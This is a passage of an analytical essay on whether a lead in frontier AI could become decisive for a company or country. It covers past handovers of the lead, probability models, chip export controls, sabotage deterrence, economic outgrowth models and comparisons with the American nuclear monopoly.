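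By April 2022 Google had PaLM, a larger model than GPT-3. It had also announced a chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. The new method was training on people's judgements of answers, which any company with a large transformer could do, so Google did not fall behind because of obsolete skills. Its reluctance to release a chatbot fits Arrow's argument, since a chatbot might have taken visitors from its search engine, though a large company also has more to fear from a product that makes embarrassing mistakes. GPT-4 kept the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index until the end of February 2024, 15 months after ChatGPT's release.

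OpenAI then lost most of its advantage. Even the November 2024 version of its GPT-4o scored 129 on the index, against 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June. But OpenAI had been working on reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. It released the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The full version led the index until late March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI and Google traded the lead after that.

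DeepSeek published a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, with a paper describing how it had trained the model. On the mix of tests Cloutier and colleagues use, R1 started 12 points behind OpenAI's model. In the previous era, the first open model to come near the frontier, Meta's Llama 2, had been 36 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each era has its own scale, so the comparison is rough. By the time an updated R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI and Google had better models, and DeepSeek never led.

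The latest shift was to agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. Anthropic had concentrated on coding rather than competing for the top reasoning scores, and it released Claude Code in May 2025. Cloutier and colleagues date the era of agents from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November. They think OpenAI was slower partly because it was working on other products, such as a web browser. By spring 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, and in late April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its coding tool, Codex, closed much of the gap.

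| Change | First mover | In front before | In front after | First mover's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 2017 | Google | Google | Google, then OpenAI | About 3 years |
| Chat models, November 2022 | OpenAI | Google and OpenAI | OpenAI | 15 months |
| Reasoning, September 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI | 6 months |
| Agents, November 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | Anthropic | 5 months |

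Who was in front is partly a matter of opinion. The first two rows may describe one slow transfer from Google to OpenAI. In the last row, Anthropic led in sales and in users' judgement, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had better test scores. An analyst could count from one to three handovers in four changes.

Many other changes at the top came from the timing of releases among companies that are nearly level, rather than from a new method. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on 18 November 2025 and lost it 23 days later to GPT-5.2 Pro, another reasoning model.

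All the first movers were American companies that already had a lot of compute or soon raised the money for it. These cases suggest that a company's lead over other rich companies is fragile when methods change. The American lead over China, however, has survived all four changes, although it shrank after reasoning models arrived.

### The case for entrenchment

Much of what makes a developer strong is useful with any method. Developers have used the same kinds of chips to train transformers, chat models and reasoning models. Data centres, electricity contracts, customers and text datasets also keep their value. If AI does the research, the leader can put its automated researchers to work on a new method the day it hears of one.

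A leader with more compute can also try more directions at once. If the chance of finding the next method first is proportional to research effort, a leader with 1.5 times the effort of all its rivals combined has a 40 per cent chance of a rival finding it first. With ten times their effort, the chance is 9 per cent. A leading company with two rivals of its own size has a 67 per cent chance of being beaten. The United States, which has five times China's compute on the AI Futures Project's estimate, has a 17 per cent chance.

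A follower that finds a new method first may still not get ahead, because a six-month lead becomes a larger gap in software quality as a takeoff goes on. On the central estimates by Chan and colleagues, a method that only the follower had would need to make the follower's software 2.5 times as good to put it in front at the start of the takeoff, but nearly 40 times as good 17 months later.

The leader can also copy the follower. In Burtsev's model, a breakthrough raises the capability ceiling of current methods and with it the reproduction number, so a developer that had been slowing down can start to accelerate again. In his transient takeoff, with the leader at 0.8 and the follower at 0.5, suppose a breakthrough raises the ceiling from 1 to 1.5. If only the follower has the new method, his formulas imply that it advances 1.8 times as fast as the leader (leaving out the delay before improvements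 feed back). If both have it, the leader advances three times as fast as the follower, so the follower gains on the leader only until the leader learns the method.

This argument has two weak points. AI researchers learn from existing research, so they may be best at improving the old method, much like the firms that Henderson studied. And a million copies of one model may keep proposing similar ideas, so the leader's extra effort would go into fewer directions than one would expect from the number of copies. Fifty smaller laboratories with different staff might explore more directions. If so, a rival's chance of finding the next method first is higher than its share of the effort.

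### A chance model

Suppose new methods arrive at random, *m* a year on average, and each one hands the lead to somebody else with probability *p*. Handovers then happen *m* × *p* times a year on average, and the chance that the leader keeps its lead without interruption for *T* years is

e^(−*m* × *p* × *T*)

*m* can be estimated from Cloutier and colleagues' eras. o1-preview came 21 months after ChatGPT, and Claude Opus 4.5 came 14 months after o1-preview. Counting back to the transformer gives longer gaps, so one change every two years is a reasonable average (*m* = 0.5). If *p* is 40 per cent, which is within the range from the four cases, the lead has a 55 per cent chance of surviving three years (e^(−0.6)). If changes come every 18 months, the chance is 45 per cent.

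Now suppose AI researchers find new methods ten times as often, so that *m* is 5. If nothing else changes, the lead has a 0.25% chance of surviving three years. The leader can make up for this only by reducing *p*.

| New methods | Chance that each hands over the lead | Lead survives three years |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 40% | 55% |
| Five a year | 40% | 0.2% |
| Five a year | 9% | 26% |
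| Five a year | 4% | 55% |
| Five a year | 2% | 74% |

If the number of changes rises tenfold, the chance of a handover at each one must fall tenfold, here from 40 to 4 per cent, just to leave the leader as secure as before. Cutting it to 2 per cent by searching alone would take 49 times the research effort of all the leader's rivals together. The leader needs less effort if it can also copy a rival's method. If a rival finds the new method first one time in six, and the leader catches up in time in seven cases out of eight, the chance of a handover, *p*, is 1/6 × 1/8, or about 2 per cent.

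The American lead over China did not change hands in any of the four cases. Laplace's rule of succession, which is common for such small samples, adds one imaginary handover and one imaginary survival, giving *p* = 1/6. The comparison of compute also gave 17 per cent, but the agreement is a coincidence. With this *p*, the American lead has a 78 per cent chance of surviving three years if there is one change every two years, and an 8 per cent chance if there are five changes a year.

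Ten times as many researchers may not find ten times as many methods, because they still have to wait for experiments. A takeoff may also be much shorter than three years. Whether a lead survives depends partly on how many changes of method happen before the takeoff ends. A takeoff that compressed ten years of progress into one, with as many new methods as ten ordinary years would bring, would have five changes. The lead would have a 14 per cent chance of surviving them at *p* = 40 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance at *p* = 2 per cent.

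A developer that loses the lead may win it back, as OpenAI did with o1. If two developers are otherwise equal, and each change of method has a 40 per cent chance of passing the lead from one to the other, the original leader has a 65 per cent chance of being in front after three years at today's rate of change. Its chance of having led throughout is only 55 per cent. At five changes a year, its chance of being in front after three years falls to 50 per cent, so having led at the start gives it no advantage.

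## Using a lead to slow rivals or to take resources first

A leader can slow a follower by cutting off its chip supply, sabotaging its projects, or securing the capital, power and engineers that both need. In the formula for a slower follower, *L* + *T*(1/κ − 1), each of these lowers κ, so the lead grows even if the leader moves no faster. Followers can use some of the same methods against the leader, so a large lead may also provoke an attack that ends it.

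### Export controls and the compute gap

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since then has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. If quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, this gap of about seven to one puts κ at about 0.37. The gap is wider when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a smaller share than before.

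The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, mostly in South-East Asia. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute China had. (A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak operations per second divided by the H100's.)

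Since 19 November 2026, a US rule aimed at this renting has required suppliers to get a licence before sending chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's compute, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, at nearly a quarter, and the consultancy Hutong Research at about 30 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters, so ChinaTalk estimates they make up a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models.

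The six months in ChinaTalk's title are how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of compute. Each tenth of the rented compute that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month to the delay at the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require stopping just over half. ChinaTalk expects the capability gap to be smaller than the compute gap because followers also copy leaders.

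The copying equation shows how much smaller it might be. If κ is 0.37 and the lead is steady at six months, the copying rate is 10.5 per cent a month. If the followers lost a third of their frontier compute, their κ would fall to 0.30 and the lead would settle at about 6.6 months. But distillation also needs chips, and if copying slowed in the same proportion as research, the lead would settle at about eight months.

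The rule might block much less compute than it targets. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, which could include much of ByteDance's compute. Middlemen may also lease chips in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

Controls also give the follower a reason to make its own chips. Chinese analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up that shift (Tao 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). DeepSeek has reportedly been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's chips (Hindustan Times, *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*). If V5 turns out well, it will be evidence that Chinese chips can train a frontier model,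 but China can't yet make many of them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. It projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory of the kind AI chips need and will get nine times as much compute out of each gigabyte, giving it about a hundred times as much compute overall. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

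Loosening the controls would help China more over the next few years than making its own chips can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s, an older Nvidia chip, in 2026 would give it more compute than its own chipmakers could supply until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But China has in effect blocked H200 imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips, giving up compute now in the hope of depending less on the United States later.

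### Taking scarce inputs first

When an input is in fixed supply, a leader that buys more of it speeds up its own research and slows the follower's. Suppose the leader has 60 units of compute and the follower has 40, so κ is 0.82. If the leader buys 20 of the follower's units, the split becomes 80 to 20 and κ drops to 0.5. If the follower loses the 20 units and nobody gets them, κ drops to 0.58, so most of the effect in this case comes from the follower's loss.

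A leader can often afford to pay more for chips. If its algorithms get twice as much work out of each chip as a rival's do, it can pay up to twice as much per chip and still make the same return. Its better products also attract more investment. The five largest American cloud and internet companies held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Frontier developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, so a leader could still increase its share a lot by outbidding other users. Epoch AI thinks the top laboratories may capture a much larger share within a few years. After that, each could grow quickly only if it took compute from the others or if chip production sped up.

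China's developers are poorly placed to outbid rivals, because its six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times worries that engineers without chips will change jobs or leave the country, in which case China would lose talent to export controls as well. China has the advantage in energy. It has produced more than the United States since 2010, and an expert quoted by TIME calls energy the key AI input in which America is least competitive. China can't use this advantage for AI while it lacks chips. If it got them, the American lead would depend on how fast the United States could build power stations.

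### Sabotage, which can also close a lead

Sabotage, such as a cyberattack that corrupts a training run or an attack on a data centre's power supply, delays the victim. If rivals delay the leader by three months, a six-month lead eventually shrinks to three. If the leader delays the follower by three months, the lead grows to nine. If each delays the other by three months, the lead stays at six months, but both reach every later level of capability three months late.

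Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They reason that a state approaching superintelligence could either succeed and dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. They think either outcome is bad enough to make sabotage worth the risk, and that sabotage is fairly easy because data centres are large, fixed and dependent on outside power. In their view, the threat of sabotage gives states less reason to try for dominance at all. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear which steps would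 lead to which responses and build data centres away from cities.

If they are right, a lead can grow only until rivals feel threatened enough to act. A developer that seemed six months from an overwhelming advantage would be less secure than one that was ahead but not close to such an advantage.

Critics doubt that the threat would work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in 2025 that the nuclear comparison is misleading, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, at a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), pointed out that progress in AI software is not visible the way a missile launch is, and that nobody has agreed on what would count as a bid for dominance. Sabotage may also only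 delay a project, since developers keep copies of their models and can train elsewhere.

These objections cast more doubt on whether the scheme would be a stable deterrent than on whether rivals would attempt sabotage. A state that can't see how far ahead its rival is might strike too late or not at all, but it might also strike a project that posed no threat. An analyst can assign some probability to an attack that delays the leader by months, and raise that probability as the lead grows and becomes more visible.

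### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also become dominant without harming anyone, by growing faster than the rest of the world. Tom Davidson examines this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), leaving aside whether other countries would use force to stop it. He stresses that his conclusions are tentative.

Countries have recently grown roughly exponentially, so an economy eight times the size of another that grows at the same rate stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all work. Countries could then turn output into more labour, and the extra labour would produce more output. He writes the result as

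*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. This is the hyperbolic law used earlier for AI capability, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Most economists, he notes, don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

Suppose the world consists of two economies that produce 60 and 40 units, do not trade or share technology, and have the same *k*. At first the larger one grows 5 per cent a year, so the smaller one grows 3.3 per cent.

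| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19.9 | 12,000 | 119 | 99% |

As with AI capability, the time lead stays fixed, here at ten years, while the larger economy's share rises. The larger economy has to grow 200-fold to reach a 99 per cent share, and by then it doubles about every 25 days. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are possible at the limit of technology. If growth levelled off at one doubling every ten years, the larger economy would never come close to 99 per cent.

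### Objections to the outgrowth argument

**Trade.** Countries that trade grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it went alone, the other three-quarters could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest alone. Davidson thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. A quarter share can't grow eightfold, so the rise has to apply to the ratio between American output and everyone else's. That ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73 per cent of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

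**Self-sufficiency.** No country makes everything it needs. Several countries each perform steps in chip production that the others can't. If the US were cut off from the Dutch firm ASML, for example, it would have to rediscover how to make the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines a case where abruptly ending trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and would still pull ahead. To recover, its output would have to double about 1.6 times, which would take 48 years if output doubled every 30 years but only 11 days if it doubled every week. A country might accept the loss if growth were already very fast. It could also separate from its trading partners gradually, or threaten to separate to get trade terms that preserved its faster growth.

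**Technology spreads.** Davidson finds this objection the most convincing. The leading country has to discover new technologies, while others can copy them, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. He also expects AI to spread because it needs physical inputs. The leader would have plenty of AI labour, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere. American AI might therefore direct German workers in German factories to build better robots, which would then be in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell that help, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

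The logarithmic copying rule gives a rough idea of how much copying would prevent dominance. Suppose the follower's economy grows only by copying the leader's, closing 11 per cent of the logarithmic gap each month, about the rate estimated for AI models. The leader can then hold 99 per cent of their combined output only if its economy doubles about every six weeks. If the leader blocks three-quarters of the copying, doubling every five and a half months is enough. Factories are probably slower to copy than software, which would help the leader.

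Blocking the spread would also mean stopping a country's own companies from selling their best products abroad, which would make the country poorer for a time. Davidson doubts that the United States in its current form would do this. He can imagine a small group doing it after a coup, using obedient AI to run the government and the economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their export controls on chips and keep advanced AI from authoritarian countries.

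A bloc that trades only within itself sets a precedent for some of its members to exclude the rest. If 100 people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could trade only with one another and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy might trust its members not to split again, and that a single country's government could prevent a split. He also considers that a bloc might accept the risk or use AI to make binding commitments, but finds these answers less convincing.

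He concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether a country would make that effort. He is also unsure whether the spread of technology would keep even an American-led bloc below 90 per cent of world output.

### Space, and a single company

A country might also take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed the rest of the solar system would control more than 99.9 per cent of all resources. It is unclear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could claim much more than 60 per cent of space. Other countries would have good reason to resist, though Davidson thinks the first to arrive might get nearly everything.

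Even dividing space in proportion to economic output could make a lead permanent. Suppose a technologically leading country reaches 90 per cent of world output. Without space, the others would eventually catch up once it reached the limits of technology. If it claims 90 per cent of the solar system before then, it keeps that share after everyone has the same technology.

Davidson thinks it is possible but unlikely that a single company would outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by buying most of the world's AI compute or sabotaging its rivals. It would then have to build more than half of the world's physical capital before another company caught up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. If the company had $1 trillion and nine months, its factories and robots would have to double in value every month to reach $512 trillion.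 Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after human-level AI, so nine doublings would take nine years. He now thinks the relevant starting point is the much better AI that would exist after a software intelligence explosion, which makes the scenario more plausible. A government would also have strong reasons to intervene during either stage.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

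Davidson's argument depends on the size of each economy. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, asks instead whether a lead in income per head feeds on itself. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. For each it tracks technology quality (how good the AI is), deployment (how much of the economy uses it) and hardware (how much of it the bloc can run). What matters is the gap between the blocs in each, measured in logarithms:

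- change in technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *m* × deployment gap
- change in deployment gap = *b* × deployment gap + *n* × technology gap
- change in hardware gap = *c* × hardware gap + *j* × income gap

The rates *a*, *b* and *c* are how fast each gap would grow or close by itself. They are negative if the follower's copying and investment close the gap, but *a* is positive if research feedback outweighs copying. The other letters describe how one gap widens another. Developers learn how to improve AI when it is widely used (*m*), better AI is worth using more widely (*n*), and higher income pays for more hardware (*j*). If the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, deployment slows, and the leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run.

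With plentiful hardware, the blocs converge if *a* + *b* is negative and *a* × *b* is greater than *m* × *n*. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each close at 20 per cent a year on their own, so *a* × *b* is 0.04. If *m* and *n* are both 0.1, *m* × *n* is 0.01 and the blocs converge. If both are 0.3, *m* × *n* is 0.09 and the blocs keep moving apart, even though either gap would close on its own.

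When hardware limits deployment, whether the blocs converge depends mainly on whether *a* × (*c* + *j*) is greater than *m* × *j*. If *a* and *c* are both −0.2 and *j* is 0.05, the blocs converge only if *m* is below 0.6. Above that, the leader can use its extra income to buy hardware fast enough to keep the follower behind. In Sytsma's range of values, the gap grows in both cases if *a* is positive.

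Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a temporary head start of 3 to 24 months. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome after 20 years. Capital is "fast" if investment responds at once to higher productivity and "slow" if the response takes years.

| Head start | Capital | Blocs converge | Gap grows but stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
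|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20 | 34 | 46 |
| 24 months | Fast | 22 | 16 | 62 |
| 3 months | Slow | 24 | 38 | 39 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20 | 21 | 58 |

A longer head start makes a hundredfold gap more likely but hardly changes how often the blocs converge. Whether they converge depends on the feedback, so the length of a lead alone isn't enough to predict whether it will grow or shrink.

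Research feedback was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. In nearly all the others, the gap came from income reinvested in hardware. Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with research feedback and 14.5 without it.

These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for *a*. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so five-eighths of the runs had research feedback strong enough to guarantee divergence. The range also limits how fast technology can spread. At −0.3, where it spreads fastest, the follower closes about 2.5 per cent of the technology gap a month, while a steady six-month lag between AI models implies about 11 per cent. Technology may well spread through a whole economy more slowly than methods spread between AI developers, but if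 it spread as fast, many more runs would converge.

The report lists other limits. AI replaces human labour perfectly in the main model, each bloc makes a single good, and the model doesn't explicitly include trade between blocs. It also assumes constant parameters, no sudden breakthroughs and no loss of control of an AI. Sytsma measures income, not military power, and says the results are not forecasts. He notes that the gap would level off at a very large size if the follower copied faster as it fell further behind.

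A country's share of world output depends on its population as well as its income per head. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so if its income per head were 100 times everyone else's, it would produce about 81 per cent of world output. In Davidson's model, a bloc of all the other countries outgrows a country with less than half of world output. In Sytsma's, a small bloc can pull away from a large one, because growth doesn't depend on total size. Sytsma's model is therefore a better guide to whether a lead in AI turns into a lead in income, and Davidson's to whether a coalition of followers could reverse that lead.

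Both conclusions depend mainly on how fast technology spreads. Davidson expects the leading country to lose its advantage unless it works hard to stop the spread, but in most of Sytsma's runs the leader pulls away without trying to.

Sytsma also simulates a follower that tries to hold the leader back with controls on chips, supply chains and infrastructure. If the follower waits until the leader's income is five times its own, even the strongest controls prevent a hundredfold gap in only 12 per cent of runs with research feedback, compared with 93 per cent of runs without it. If the follower acts early, the 12 per cent rises to about 25 per cent. A follower that expects a takeoff therefore has to act before it can be sure one is happening, which makes preventive sabotage more tempting and raises the risk of sabotage based on a false alarm.

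## How long and how large a lead must be to be decisive

A lead is decisive if it lets the leader reach a goal before anyone can stop it. The capability gap must be large enough for that goal and stay that large for longer than the conversion time, the time the leader needs to turn its AI into fielded weapons, defences, factories or political control. For example, an AI that can design a perfect missile interceptor doesn't protect the leader until the interceptors are built.

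The gap lasts until the follower has an answer. Suppose the leader reaches some capability in month 0 and needs *C* months for conversion. The follower reaches the same capability *L* months later and needs another *r* months to build its answer. The leader gets to use its advantage only if

*C* < *L* + *r*

and the difference between the two sides is the number of months it has to use it. The response time *r* is zero if the follower's AI can immediately repair the software flaws that the leader planned to exploit. It can even be negative, because a follower that sees the leader building interceptors can start hiding its missiles before its own AI has caught up.

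### What the lead is for

| Goal | What the gap must be large enough to do | What conversion consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat a country without nuclear weapons | Overcome its armed forces | Building new weapons and learning to use them |
| Dominate a country with nuclear weapons | Also stop nearly all its warheads | Sensors and interceptors on a huge scale |
| Dominate the world economy | Outgrow every rival and stay ahead | Factories, robots and power stations |
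| Control one's own state | Replace the people who could refuse orders | Surveillance, robots and a change in who commands them |
| Pause safely | Nothing, since only time matters | The safety work itself |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two goals. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, and a "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance. An easy victory over a non-nuclear army is therefore poor evidence that the same lead would bring a strategic monopoly.

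Economic dominance probably takes the longest to achieve, because the leader has to build factories and power stations. A lead of a few months matters only if something keeps it growing, so Sytsma separates temporary first-mover gains from self-reinforcing advantages.

A group seeking control of its own state hardly needs a lead over foreign developers, because its opponents are the army, the courts and the public. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagines millions of robotic police officers that always obey, which would remove the risk of a coup or a popular revolt. Kokotajlo has pointed to a route that needs less hardware, in which a company takes over its own government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, with some skulduggery, without fighting the army.

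To pause without losing its lead, a developer only needs its rivals to take longer than the pause to catch up. Aschenbrenner thinks a developer might have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make its AI safe. He expects that a developer with a two-month lead would race on, while a two-year lead would leave plenty of room to pause.

### From thirty years to a few months

Kokotajlo estimated that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for military domination. He rated countries like chess players, with a 400-point advantage meaning a win about nine times in ten. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete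 by 1860. For a takeoff 10 to 100 times faster than the Industrial Revolution, he divided the 30 years by the same factor, which gives his range. He later withdrew his argument that a project could keep such a lead, but not his estimate of how long a lead it would need.

Kokotajlo admitted that the ratings are guesses, and readers found several problems with them. One replied that the Germany of 1939 depended on trade that the world of 1910 could not provide, and that the industry of 1910 could not have made enough fuel or steel for its tanks. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have conquered western Europe before running out, or reorganised its economy within a year or two. The reader also brought up Afghanistan, where the United States had a technological lead of roughly the right length and still failed politically. Kokotajlo accepted the example but wasn't sure what it implied for AI.

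Another reader objected that the 30 years apply to great powers, which are already a large part of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, so it would have to double about 17 times to match the rest. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had less than a hundred-thousandth of Mexico's income and population when he landed, yet ruled it three years later. Hendrycks and his co-authors use the same comparison, writing that the only state with superintelligence might be as overwhelming "as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs" (quoted in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). But Cortés also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting.

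Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead in technology until it could easily win a war, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He did not think a company could do the same, because it would need a large share of the world's spending to have more compute than everyone else combined, and it would then be more like a coalition of states. A company that kept its technology to itself would also earn less than rivals that sold theirs, so it would fall behind in chips. Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax the whole economy to pay for a secret project. He also doubted that a company could take over the world by selling products, since a government would nationalise or tax it first, or others would copy it.

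Scaling the lead from 30 years to 0.3 also assumes that converting research into hardware speeds up as much as research does. If the whole economy ran a hundred times faster, a fleet that now takes five years to build would take 18 days. If AI speeds up only research, the fleet still takes five years, and a lead of 0.3 years runs out long before the ships are ready. The estimate therefore fits a takeoff in which factories speed up too, but is too short for one that happens mostly in software.

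### Claims that months would be enough

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his historical comparison. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had prepared its defences, but the American-led coalition beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would have the same effect. In a rapid intelligence explosion, he writes, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because a few months might separate human-level AI from much more capable systems.

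His shorter figure, of months, relies on weapons that need little construction, such as hacking that shuts down an entire military, small drone swarms that threaten a country's leaders, and engineered diseases. The rest of his list, including billions of drones and millions of interceptors, needs factories, and he expects an industrial expansion to take years. The shorter figure therefore depends mainly on hacking, which could turn an AI lead into a military advantage very quickly, though a victim with similar AI could also repair its systems quickly.

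The Gulf War also had a limited aim. The coalition freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, where he stayed for another 12 years. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, counts the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as failures to impose a preferred government despite overwhelming superiority. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. Nobody has tried very hard, since there is nothing to gain there. The example is better evidence of what moral limits rule out than of what force could achieve.

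Amodei has claimed that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case for racing, the United States has about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted almost 12 times as much private AI investment in 2024, yet no lasting capability gap has followed. This is evidence that leads do not last automatically, but it is weaker evidence about a lead during a takeoff, because AI was doing little AI research at the time.

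### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For just over four years, only the United States had the most destructive weapon ever made. The Soviet Union needed that long even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. In that time the United States neither dominated the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb.

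In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the main reasons the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. The United States also could not quickly turn its monopoly into a decisive advantage, because in the first years it had few bombs and could deliver them only by aircraft, while the Soviet army stood in the middle of Europe.

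The United States never tried to dominate other countries while it alone had nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell whether its bombs would have been enough. But a country can clearly be the sole holder of a powerful weapon for a long period without dominating others. Analysts therefore have to estimate separately whether a leader could use its advantage to dominate and whether it would. If a leader has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and a 20 per cent chance of using it once gained, the chance of domination is 10 per cent.

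The American nuclear monopoly is a weaker guide to what a leader in AI would do. Using atomic bombs meant killing huge numbers of people. AI might offer ways to disarm an opponent with fewer deaths, and a government that doesn't answer to voters might have fewer scruples. But the monopoly lasted four years, which is long compared with leads in AI.

### Can AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author, told Rodriguez that an attacker could remove this capability in three ways. It could destroy all the enemy's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that survive.

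Submarines make the first way very hard. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers have to listen for very quiet vessels across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. Each submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one may be ruinous. If a country has ten at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding and sinking each, the chance of sinking all ten is only about 60 per cent. To raise that to 95 per cent, the attacker needs a 99.5 per cent chance against each submarine, and it can't rehearse the attack on the real target.

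*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how tempting such a strike would be. An attacker that expects to succeed with probability π should strike only if victory is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π

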